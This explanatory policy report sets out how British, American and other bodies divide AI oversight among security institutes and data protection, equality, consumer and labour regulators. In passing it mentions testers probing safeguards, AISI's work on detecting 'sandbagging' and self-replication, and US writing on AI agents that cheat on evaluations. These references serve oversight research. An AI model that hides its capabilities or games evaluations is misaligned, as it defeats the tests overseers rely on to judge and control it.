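# Dividing Responsibility for AI Between Security Institutes and Data Protection, Equality, Consumer and Labour Authorities

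## What security institutes and rights and consumer authorities each do

Governments divide responsibility for the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) among several kinds of public body. Since 2023 Britain, the United States, Japan and others have set up AI security institutes, also called AI safety institutes. These technical bodies inside government test the most capable models for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, or behaviour that people can no longer control. Older authorities still handle privacy, discrimination, the treatment of customers and conditions at work, under laws that apply to AI much as they apply to other software or human managers. A single AI model can raise all of these problems at once, and the bodies differ in what they examine, what they can order and whom they answer to.

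### Testing models and advising ministers

The British institute, AISI, is the best documented. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its main work is evaluation, in which staff give a model tasks and measure what it can do and how it behaves. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before the developer releases the model.

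A developer gives the institute access to a model before its public release. Testers set the model problems that stand in for parts of a real attack, such as finding a flaw in software, and try to get around the safeguards that should make it refuse. They pass their findings to the developer, which can fix the weakness, delay the release or go ahead anyway. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists what the early British tests covered: help with cyberattacks, expert-level chemistry and biology, the ability to carry out chains of actions that people might struggle to control, and weaknesses in safeguards. The range has since widened. The AI Security Institute says it has tested more than 30 advanced models, and its staff have built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and tried out ways to catch "sandbagging", where a model hides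 how capable it is during a test.

Companies also test their own models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that the government should test them as well because outsiders could not verify the companies' results and some national security tests need very sensitive knowledge. For example, testers need to know the correct answer to a question about a nerve agent to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or merely wrong.

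The institute also does research, for example on how to keep control of a system that does not quite behave as its makers intended. The AI Security Institute says its grants to outside researchers total more than £15 million, and it gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests. It also advises ministers. In November 2026 its directors used de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to brief the Prime Minister on the growing risks. He asked them to publish it, and on the same day announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

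Access to the Prime Minister gives AISI influence but not legal power. A regulator has statutory powers to demand information, order changes or impose penalties, whereas an adviser can only persuade. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the institute as "not a regulator" and said it would not designate any system as safe or hold responsibility for release decisions. So if AISI's staff find that a new model gives real help to someone planning an attack, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot stop the release.

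In November 2026, Britain still had neither a legal right of access to models nor a power to halt deployment, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The first of these problems had already arisen in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) describes how the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days and had no legal means of regaining it sooner.

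### What has changed since 2024

Araujo and colleagues' account, written in October 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is now partly out of date. It looks mainly at the British, American and Japanese institutes, which it calls the first wave. These were small technical bodies within government, with little bureaucracy and no regulatory powers. Their mandate covered the safety of advanced AI rather than all AI matters. Testing was their central task, and their research, standards work and cooperation contributed to it.

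Most of this still fits AISI, which remains a technical body focused on testing, with no power to compel anyone. It has grown since the 2024 account, which described "dozens of researchers". By its own figures, it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Of the claims Araujo and colleagues made, the one that has aged worst is that institutes had avoided political complications by staying out of regulation. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that in July 2026 the government moved AISI from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. By October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks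 with little supervision. Araujo and colleagues also supposed that being part of government helped the institutes bargain for access, since companies that refused might face tougher rules later. The 17 days in 2026 suggest that this advantage is limited, because a different government with more power over the companies could obstruct access.

The institutes are also rather unequal. Of the three in the first wave, only the British one had published significant results from concrete tests by 2024, and Japan's had said that it would do no research and development of its own. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that followed. The EU AI Office, which Araujo and colleagues treated as related to the institutes, is the main exception on powers because it is also a regulator.

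### Authorities that enforce the law

Data protection, equality, consumer and labour bodies (here called "rights and consumer authorities") start from a legal duty and check whether anyone has broken it.

**Data protection authorities** enforce the law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. In Britain that law is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. An organisation must have a lawful ground for using personal data, tell people how it uses their data, and keep the data accurate and secure. Extra safeguards apply when a computer makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. The authority can demand documents, carry out audits, order an organisation to stop using data, and impose fines. In Britain, fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

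The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as Britain's data protection authority on 30 September 2026, keeping its independence and existing powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A board now runs it in place of a single commissioner, as Markson explained in *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (2026). Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their data can complain to the Commission. Organisations must also have their own complaints procedure from 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

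The ICO has formal enforcement powers, but complaints rarely led it to use them in 2024. *Reset the ICO*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, counts one case of "regulatory action" out of 25,582 complaints that year. The group wants the regulator reformed, and its figure would leave out complaints that ended in informal advice to the organisation.

**Equality bodies** deal with discrimination. In England, Scotland and Wales, the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, disability and age. It can investigate an organisation it suspects of breaking the Act, issue a notice requiring changes, go to court, or support an individual's case, but it cannot impose fines. People who want compensation bring their own claim, in an employment tribunal if the dispute is about work.

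**Consumer authorities** act against traders who mislead people or treat them unfairly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave Britain's Competition and Markets Authority the power to fine such traders without first going to court. Local trading standards officers enforce much of the same law. Firms that exaggerate what their AI products can do fall under the same rules as sellers of other consumer goods.

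**Labour authorities** enforce minimum standards at work. In many countries, one labour inspectorate does most of this, while in Britain the Fair Work Agency deals with matters such as the minimum wage and the conduct of employment agencies, the Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers at work, and tribunals hear unfair dismissal claims.

Advisory ethics councils have a different role. The German Ethics Council, for example, brings together lawyers, philosophers, doctors, theologians and others to publish opinions on what society ought to allow, including a long one on AI in 2023. Like AISI, it cannot order anybody to do anything, but it does not test products as AISI does, so its opinion will be of little help in judging whether a model due out next month can write a working cyberattack.

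The table uses British bodies as examples, apart from the ethics council.

| Body | Question it asks | What it examines | Instruments | Who can complain to it | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security institute (AISI) | Could this model cause or enable serious harm? | The model, before and after release | Tests, research, advice | Nobody has a legal right to | Ministers, through the Cabinet Office |
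| Data protection authority (Information Commission) | Does this organisation handle personal data lawfully? | Use of personal data, including in training a model | Demands for information, audits, orders, fines | People whose data an organisation holds or uses | Parliament; tribunals on appeal |
| Equality body (Equality and Human Rights Commission) | Does this practice discriminate unlawfully? | Decisions by employers and services, and their effects | Investigations, notices, court action, support for claimants | Anyone can report a concern; claims go to a tribunal or court | Parliament and its sponsoring minister; courts |
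| Consumer authority (Competition and Markets Authority) | Has a trader misled consumers or treated them unfairly? | Advertising, contracts, sales methods | Investigations, orders, fines | Anyone can report; the authority picks its cases | Parliament; courts on appeal |
| Labour authority (Fair Work Agency) | Do workers get what the law guarantees them? | Employers' and agencies' records and conduct | Inspections, orders to repay, penalties | Workers and people acting for them | The business secretary; tribunals and courts |
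| Advisory ethics council (German Ethics Council) | What ought society to allow? | Technologies and policies in general | Published opinions | Nobody | Reports to parliament and government |

### Models and their uses

The third column of the table obscures an important distinction between model-level and use-level scrutiny. A model is the trained component that produces text, scores or decisions. A product maker builds a system around it, and an organisation then uses that system. Model-level scrutiny examines what the model can do, whoever uses it, while use-level scrutiny examines what one organisation does with it to particular people. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a teaching text on EU law, draws a similar distinction between the GDPR, which governs what one does with data, and the EU AI Act, which governs the technology that does it.

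AISI deals mostly with models themselves and the other authorities mostly with how they are used, but the division is not strict. Training a model is itself a use of personal data, which is why, according to the same text, the Italian data protection authority opened proceedings against the companies behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Some effects of a model also appear only in use, and as early as 2023 the British government expected AISI to study effects on society partly after release, through usage data and incident reports.

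In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a software firm builds it into a recruitment tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A British supermarket chain buys the tool and interviews every applicant who scores above 70.

AISI may test the model before it comes out, if the developer agrees. Testers would look at the areas in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025): cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Even if they find nothing alarming, the supermarket still won't know whether the model ranks job applicants fairly, because nobody tested it for that. The Information Commission could already take an interest at this stage if the developer trained the model on personal data without a lawful ground.

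Next the software firm writes the instructions that turn the model into a recruitment tool, including one to mark down applicants for gaps in employment. The firm advertises the tool as free of bias. The Competition and Markets Authority's consumer powers would not normally apply to this sale, because consumer law mainly protects individuals and the supermarket is a business. Separate, narrower rules cover misleading marketing between businesses. If the firm also sold jobseekers a version for improving their applications, ordinary consumer law would apply to those sales.

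Data protection law requires the supermarket to assess the risks to applicants before it switches the tool on, because scoring people for jobs can seriously affect them. The supermarket must also tell applicants how it will use their data. If the tool rejects people without meaningful human involvement, they must be able to contest the result and have a person look at it. The Information Commission can ask for the paperwork at any time, but it may well hear of the tool only when somebody complains.

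Now suppose 500 men and 500 women apply. The tool puts 100 of the men (20%) and 60 of the women (12%) above the line, largely because more of the women had taken time out to raise children. This may be indirect discrimination, which is when a rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is unlawful unless the supermarket can show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A rejected applicant could take the supermarket to an employment tribunal, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could support her or open its own investigation.

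The gap between 20% and 12% depends on the software firm's instruction, the supermarket's cut-off and who applied, as well as on the model. If the firm dropped the instruction, the gap might shrink with the model unchanged. Testing the model could still catch part of the problem. For instance, testers could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores. But equal scores would not settle the legal question about this supermarket and these applicants.

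The labour authorities have a limited role. The Fair Work Agency would have reason to investigate if an employment agency ran the tool and broke the rules on how agencies treat jobseekers, or if the supermarket later used similar software to plan shifts and some staff's pay fell below the minimum wage.

Some months later the developer updates the model, and the scores shift. The supermarket's legal duties still apply, even if no one there has noticed the change. AISI might test the new version too, but again only if the developer agrees, and the tests would cover cyberattacks and weapons, not how the model scores CVs.

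## How Britain narrowed its institute's remit

When the British government founded AISI in November 2023, it expected staff to study bias, privacy and manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. On paper, this included testing how a model scores CVs. In February 2025 a new government removed bias from the institute's remit and renamed the institute. In July 2026 another prime minister abolished the science department, which had housed AISI and been responsible for much of the policy on the subjects AISI had given up.

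### The founding paper

In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave four priorities for the institute's early evaluations:

- abilities that could help criminals and other attackers, such as hacking, chemistry, persuasion and large-scale disinformation
- effects on society
- how well a system's safeguards stand up to attack
- loss of human control over a system

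DSIT's list of effects on society named psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, damage to democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described the remit just as broadly. He said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

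This would have covered the recruitment tool in the supermarket example. AISI's staff could have run the paired-CV test on a new model and passed the result to the Equality and Human Rights Commission before any employer used the model.

DSIT also suggested research on tools for finding bias in training data and on ways to measure AI's diffuse effects on society. It thought AISI might help set up a channel for academics and the public to report harms. Besides frontier models, the institute could examine narrow systems, built for one task, if the potential for harm was high.

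These were DSIT's intentions. It wrote that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, but it did not promise equal effort on each. It also expected AISI to build on the work of others, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches data and AI.

The paper's definitions also make the later change of name rather confusing. DSIT defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological, social and economic harms. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. By those definitions, an "AI Security Institute" would mostly help AI companies keep hackers out. But the 2025 government used "security" to mean protecting the country and its citizens from the dangers of AI, so the name alone does not show where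 the new boundary lies.

### The 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that AISI's scientists were studying how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not the public can download them.

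Loss of control stayed in the remit, although Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported as the news broke that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at it. Kyle said in the speech that AISI's staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic.

What the government excluded is harder to pin down, because it used different words each time:

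- In the Munich speech, Kyle said that AISI's staff were not looking into freedom of speech and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".
- In the press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".
- In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said that the work "does not centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.
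- In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that AISI would not focus on issues "such as" bias or freedom of speech.

The speech and the press release differ in substance. Deciding what counts as bias is a legal and political judgement, and Kyle reasonably kept AISI out of it because its staff are scientists, not politicians. That reason does not cover measuring bias, which the press release ruled out as a focus. A scientist can report that a model scores women's CVs four points lower than identical CVs from men, and leave a tribunal to decide whether an employer broke the law by relying on the scores.

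The words "such as" in the letter also leave the list of exclusions open. Kyle did not mention privacy, psychological effects, persuasion or misinformation in any of the four documents, although DSIT had included all of them, or something close to them, in the founding paper. Freedom of speech, by contrast, does not appear in the founding paper. Meyer attributed the change to American politics. That week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and the Trump administration was hostile to diversity programmes and to talk of AI safety. The timing fits that explanation, but Kyle gave security and economic growth as his reasons.

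No law set the institute's remit, so Kyle could remove bias from it without legislation. He announced the change at a conference and wrote to Parliament ten days later. A future minister could restore bias to the remit just as easily.

### Whether the work changed

In the press release announcing that AISI would not focus on bias, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that the focus had been on security from the start. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, a DSIT spokesperson said that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities.

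The spokesperson was wrong about bias. DSIT had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities" in its founding paper.

Kyle and Hogarth have a better case, because they were describing what the staff did. Most of AISI's founding priorities concerned misuse, safeguards and control, and none of the early tests that Araujo and colleagues listed was about bias. However, Meyer found that AISI had invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion, and on AI that reinforces social biases when transport or emergency services use it. So AISI had some work on bias that a narrower remit could cut, though probably not much.

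The renaming seems to have changed the remit more than the daily work. Until February 2025, anyone could cite the founding paper when asking why AISI had published so little on discrimination. The government can now answer that other bodies are responsible for the subject.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has meanwhile kept studying other effects of AI on people. In October 2026 its home page featured a study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training and instructing the models to be persuasive made them better at changing people's minds, but also tended to make their claims less accurate. For its *Frontier AI Trends* report, AISI also surveyed about 2,000 people in Britain, and roughly a third said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

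The persuasion research fits a security remit, since a hostile state could use a persuasive chatbot to interfere in an election. In 2023 DSIT listed persuasion twice, once as a tool for malicious actors and once as an effect on society. Research on emotional support is harder to explain as security work. No attacker is involved when a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening, and the model may be doing just what its developer intended. If AISI can study that, its staff could also study biased CV scores without stretching the idea of security any further, but the minister's instruction prevents them from doing so.

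The table compares the founding paper with the February 2025 documents and with AISI's later work.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Kyle's documents, 2025 | AISI's work since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | In | In | Regular tests |
| Loss of control | In | In | Tests of autonomous behaviour |
| Child sexual abuse images | No mention | In | Criminal misuse team |
| Persuasion and manipulation | In | No mention | Large experiments |
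| Psychological effects | In | No mention | Survey on emotional support |
| Privacy | In | No mention | Not a main area of the trends report |
| Bias and discrimination | In | Out | Not a main area of the trends report |

The official description of the AI Security Institute's mission on its government page does not settle the matter either. AISI's stated task is to give governments scientific knowledge about the risks of advanced AI, and apart from the institute's name, nothing in that description limits the risks to security.

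### What the critics objected to

Critics of the renaming wanted quite different things, and some of their complaints would have applied to the old institute as well.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, thought the institute was already too narrow. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), its head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, argued that the government should have made it an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI. She also said that AISI had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons, which supports Hogarth's account of the early work and comes from a critic of the institute. Her proposal would have left open who should test the most capable models.

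The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, was concerned about how well AISI would do security work. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that AISI might examine the use of frontier models in defence. She pointed out that attackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and extract sensitive data used to train them. But she feared that the systems would be declared safe too early on the basis of superficial checks, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

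Khlaaf's objection about independence seemed timely because the government announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic in the same press release. A different unit had arranged that deal, which was about public services, but AISI itself depends on developers' goodwill to see their models before release. Adding bias back to the remit would not make AISI more independent, so Khlaaf's objection needs a different remedy, such as a legal right of access to models.

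Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected to the removal of ethical questions from the institute's remit. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called the move a "disappointing downgrade" and argued that security and transparency support each other. He was especially worried about the data that companies use to train their models. If the government took no interest in it, he said, the most powerful internet platforms would make choices about that data out of public view. DSIT had suggested in 2023 that AISI might build tools to check training data for bias, but AISI never had the power to make a company hand over its data.

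The objection most relevant to the division of responsibility came from Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute. He told The Independent that the government risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed after promising to deal with them through AISI, and he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Public bodies in such scandals have usually relied on fairly simple scoring systems, which an institute devoted to frontier models might well have missed. But AISI's founding paper had also allowed it to examine narrow systems.

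Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias in AI and had received no answer when his article came out. Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and DSIT's work on AI assurance in his letter and written statement ten days after the announcement.

### What became of the two programmes

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a grant competition for projects that find and reduce bias in AI systems. DSIT launched it in 2023 with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and with support from the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The assessors had picked all four winners by July 2024, according to ACE, a Home Office unit that works with technology suppliers (ACE, 2024). The challenge ended in March 2025 (DSIT, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2025), so it had at most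 five weeks left when Kyle told Parliament that it was dealing with bias. DSIT published the findings in December 2025 and announced no second round.

The projects did useful work for a little over £465,000. In one, on CV screening, the software company Coefficient Systems and its partner Bays Consulting used a language model to write CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name. They then asked nine language models to rank the CVs for four jobs, 200 times for each job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. For example, one model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a senior software engineering post. A single fairness score for that model, averaged across jobs, could have hidden both biases because they might cancel out.

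AISI runs this sort of repeated test in other fields, and a small company ran this one with part of a small grant, so it is hard to argue that testing a model for bias is impractical. The results also show why such testing would not be enough, since an employer would still need to know how the model behaved for its own vacancies.

Researchers at King's College London studied a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. After checking more than 10,000 patient records, they found that it did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. Changes to the model's design made its performance more stable for those patients. The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that alerts tutors to struggling students.

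Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute tested a model that classifies the sentiment of financial news. They found no significant difference in how it treated richer and poorer parts of the world, although its results on real news were inconsistent. DSIT nonetheless concluded that all four projects had detected some level of bias, which slightly overstates the Turing result.

The grants paid for a few studies and some free software, including a toolkit that developers can use to test recruitment systems. They do not replace AISI, because they did not give anybody the ongoing job of testing new models.

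Kyle's other answer, AI assurance, means checking an AI system and giving others grounds to trust it, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts. The government has continued this work, mainly by trying to build up an industry. In the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UK ministers promised to help create an assurance profession with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills its members need and, later, certificates. They also considered accrediting assurance firms and certifying their methods, but decided that the market was not mature enough. The plan does not include certifying AI products.

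Assurance firms' services need quality control. The government admitted in the roadmap that their quality is unclear, and cited an estimate from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful measures.

Progress has been slow. The consortium due to write the code of ethics only started work in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The roadmap does not oblige a supermarket, for example, to hire an auditor to check its recruitment tool, but if it chooses to, the plans should in time make it easier to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

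Much of the new money may also go to other problems. The government set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support new ways of handling the risks of "high-capability AI systems". The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the fund as working alongside AISI's work on advanced AI security. Research on bias in a very capable model might qualify, but the fund's stated focus is closer to AISI's agenda than to bias in the average recruitment tool.

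AISI has joined the assurance work. Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement* (2026) reported that a new centre at the National Physical Laboratory would bring together AISI, government departments, regulators and companies. According to techUK, the laboratory and AISI lead the measurement side of the assurance programme, which aims in part to check that systems behave fairly. So AISI's staff may yet help others measure bias through the programme that Kyle presented as the alternative to AISI for dealing with it.

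### The July 2026 reorganisation

Kyle had argued in 2025 that his department, DSIT, was still dealing with bias. That was reasonable at the time, because DSIT ran the fairness and assurance programmes, sponsored the data protection regulator and was responsible for online safety. One secretary of state could see most of the relevant work and ask officials in different teams to talk to each other.

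That arrangement lasted another 17 months. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. The Cabinet Office announced that it would take over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Online safety, misinformation and disinformation went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The same reorganisation that brought AISI into the Cabinet Office moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity from there to the local government department. That office makes equality policy for ministers and is separate from the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

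| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Online safety | DSIT | DCMS |
| Sponsorship of the data protection regulator | DSIT | DCMS |
| Equality policy | Cabinet Office | Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government |

The government's reason was that technology now runs through every part of the economy and public services, and that a separate department would keep it apart from them. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that by trying to embed AI policy everywhere, Burnham may have spread it so thinly that nobody can grasp it. Besides the moves in the table, the business department took on AI adoption and frontier technologies, and the government's AI incubator went to DCMS. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people working on technology policy would have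 to speak to three times as many officials as before.

Some of this is disruption that comes with any reorganisation, and it will pass. Online safety may even have gained, because one department now oversees Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, whereas two departments previously shared that role.

The effect on the division between security and other harms could last longer. Suppose AISI's staff notice, while testing a model for something else, that it reveals personal details from its training data and ranks women's CVs lower than men's. In 2025 they could have taken the privacy problem to data protection colleagues in their own department. Now officials in the Cabinet Office would have to raise it with DCMS, and the discrimination with the local government department. They could still go straight to the regulators, which do not need a minister's permission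 to investigate. But ministers in several departments would have to agree on any new law or extra funding.

AISI is now much closer to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that Leung also advises the AI Taskforce, the central unit that drives AI strategy. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that he was working closely with the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, on new social harms such as sexual images made without consent. That link depends on the two ministers getting on well, and it leaves out discrimination at work, which is not part of Nandy's brief.

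### Who sponsors the Information Commission

The Cabinet Office's July announcement did not mention data protection or the ICO, which the Information Commission has since replaced. DSIT was the regulator's sponsoring department until DSIT closed. A sponsoring department usually oversees a public body's funding and senior appointments without directing its decisions. According to the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026), dated 15 July, DSIT was still seeking a chair for the new commission, with applications due by 19 August, by which time the department had closed.

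DCMS has taken over sponsorship of the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator. On 29 July, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Review of UK data protection regulator handed to govt's culture department* that DCMS had inherited a planned review of the regulator. In September, DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) listed the commission among public bodies and marked it as directly accountable to Parliament. On 26 November, Nandy (2026) launched the review and called DCMS the commission's sponsoring department in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*.

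The review follows the resignation of the former Information Commissioner, after an investigation upheld multiple allegations about his conduct. Karon Monaghan, a barrister specialising in employment and equality law, will examine how the organisation handles concerns, how its leadership works in practice, and whether there are lessons to learn from its relationship with the sponsoring department. She expects to report in the first quarter of 2027. The regulator that deals with AI and personal data will therefore have a new sponsor and be under outside review during its first months with a new board.

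## How the United States and other countries divide the work

Four months after Peter Kyle renamed AISI, the Trump administration narrowed the American institute's remit in much the same way. Since then, American security officials have found a way to take models off the market, while federal agencies have pulled back from addressing some kinds of discrimination and consumer harm and left more of that work to the states. Other governments have divided the work differently. In Singapore, one public body oversees both AI testing and data protection. Australia asked its institute to look at everyday harms as well as advanced risks, and Brazil's Senate voted to have the data protection authority coordinate AI regulation.

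### The American centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview from late 2024, puts its budget at $10 million. Its staff tested models for dangerous abilities and also worked on standards for labelling AI-generated content to help counter misinformation. Elizabeth Kelly, then its director, said the institute wanted to reduce both present and future risks.

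In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, changed the institute's remit and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the new remit. The centre's staff make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They compare American AI with that of rival countries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and help companies write voluntary standards. They also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which gives a testing body a stake in how strictly other countries regulate.

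Lutnick said the reason was that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is hard to reconcile with the old institute's powers, since it could not regulate and saw models from Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements those companies had signed.

Lutnick did not mention bias, which Kyle had excluded by name, or privacy, consumers or workers. He also left out loss of control, which Kyle had kept. The words "such as" still give the centre some room to cover other subjects, and its staff have used it to write about AI agents that cheat on evaluations and about how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing.

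The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), so the centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump's renaming order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, according to Sam (2026) in *Trump Renames AI to Super Intelligence*, so the new term does not limit the centre to machines cleverer than people. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

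The centre's published work fits its remit. NIST lists evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Z.ai's GLM-5, as well as joint work with AISI. Its draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, is open for comment until February 2027. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, evaluate AI before the government purchases it. A buyer can ask for any test, including one for bias, so procurement could bring everyday harms back into the centre's work without a change of remit, though the remit does not require the centre to cover them.

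### Early access to new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the administration began to want more than voluntary agreements with a small civilian centre. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a procedure along these lines:

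- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability.
- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.
- The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
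- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

Trump's stated reason was that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises new national security concerns, which the government should handle by working with industry. He described the framework as voluntary and ruled out using that section of the order to require a licence for new models.

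The order moved the most important decision, what counts as a covered model, away from the centre that tests models in the open and gave it to the NSA director. NIST's director is only consulted, through the commerce secretary. The threshold also depends on hacking ability alone, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would not qualify, although biosecurity is one of the centre's priorities.

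Officials had settled the details of the tests by 3 August, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September. This leaves questions open, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The answer matters to AISI because the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from the institute, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri described.

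### The export-control letter

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict access to AI models without a voluntary framework. It told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

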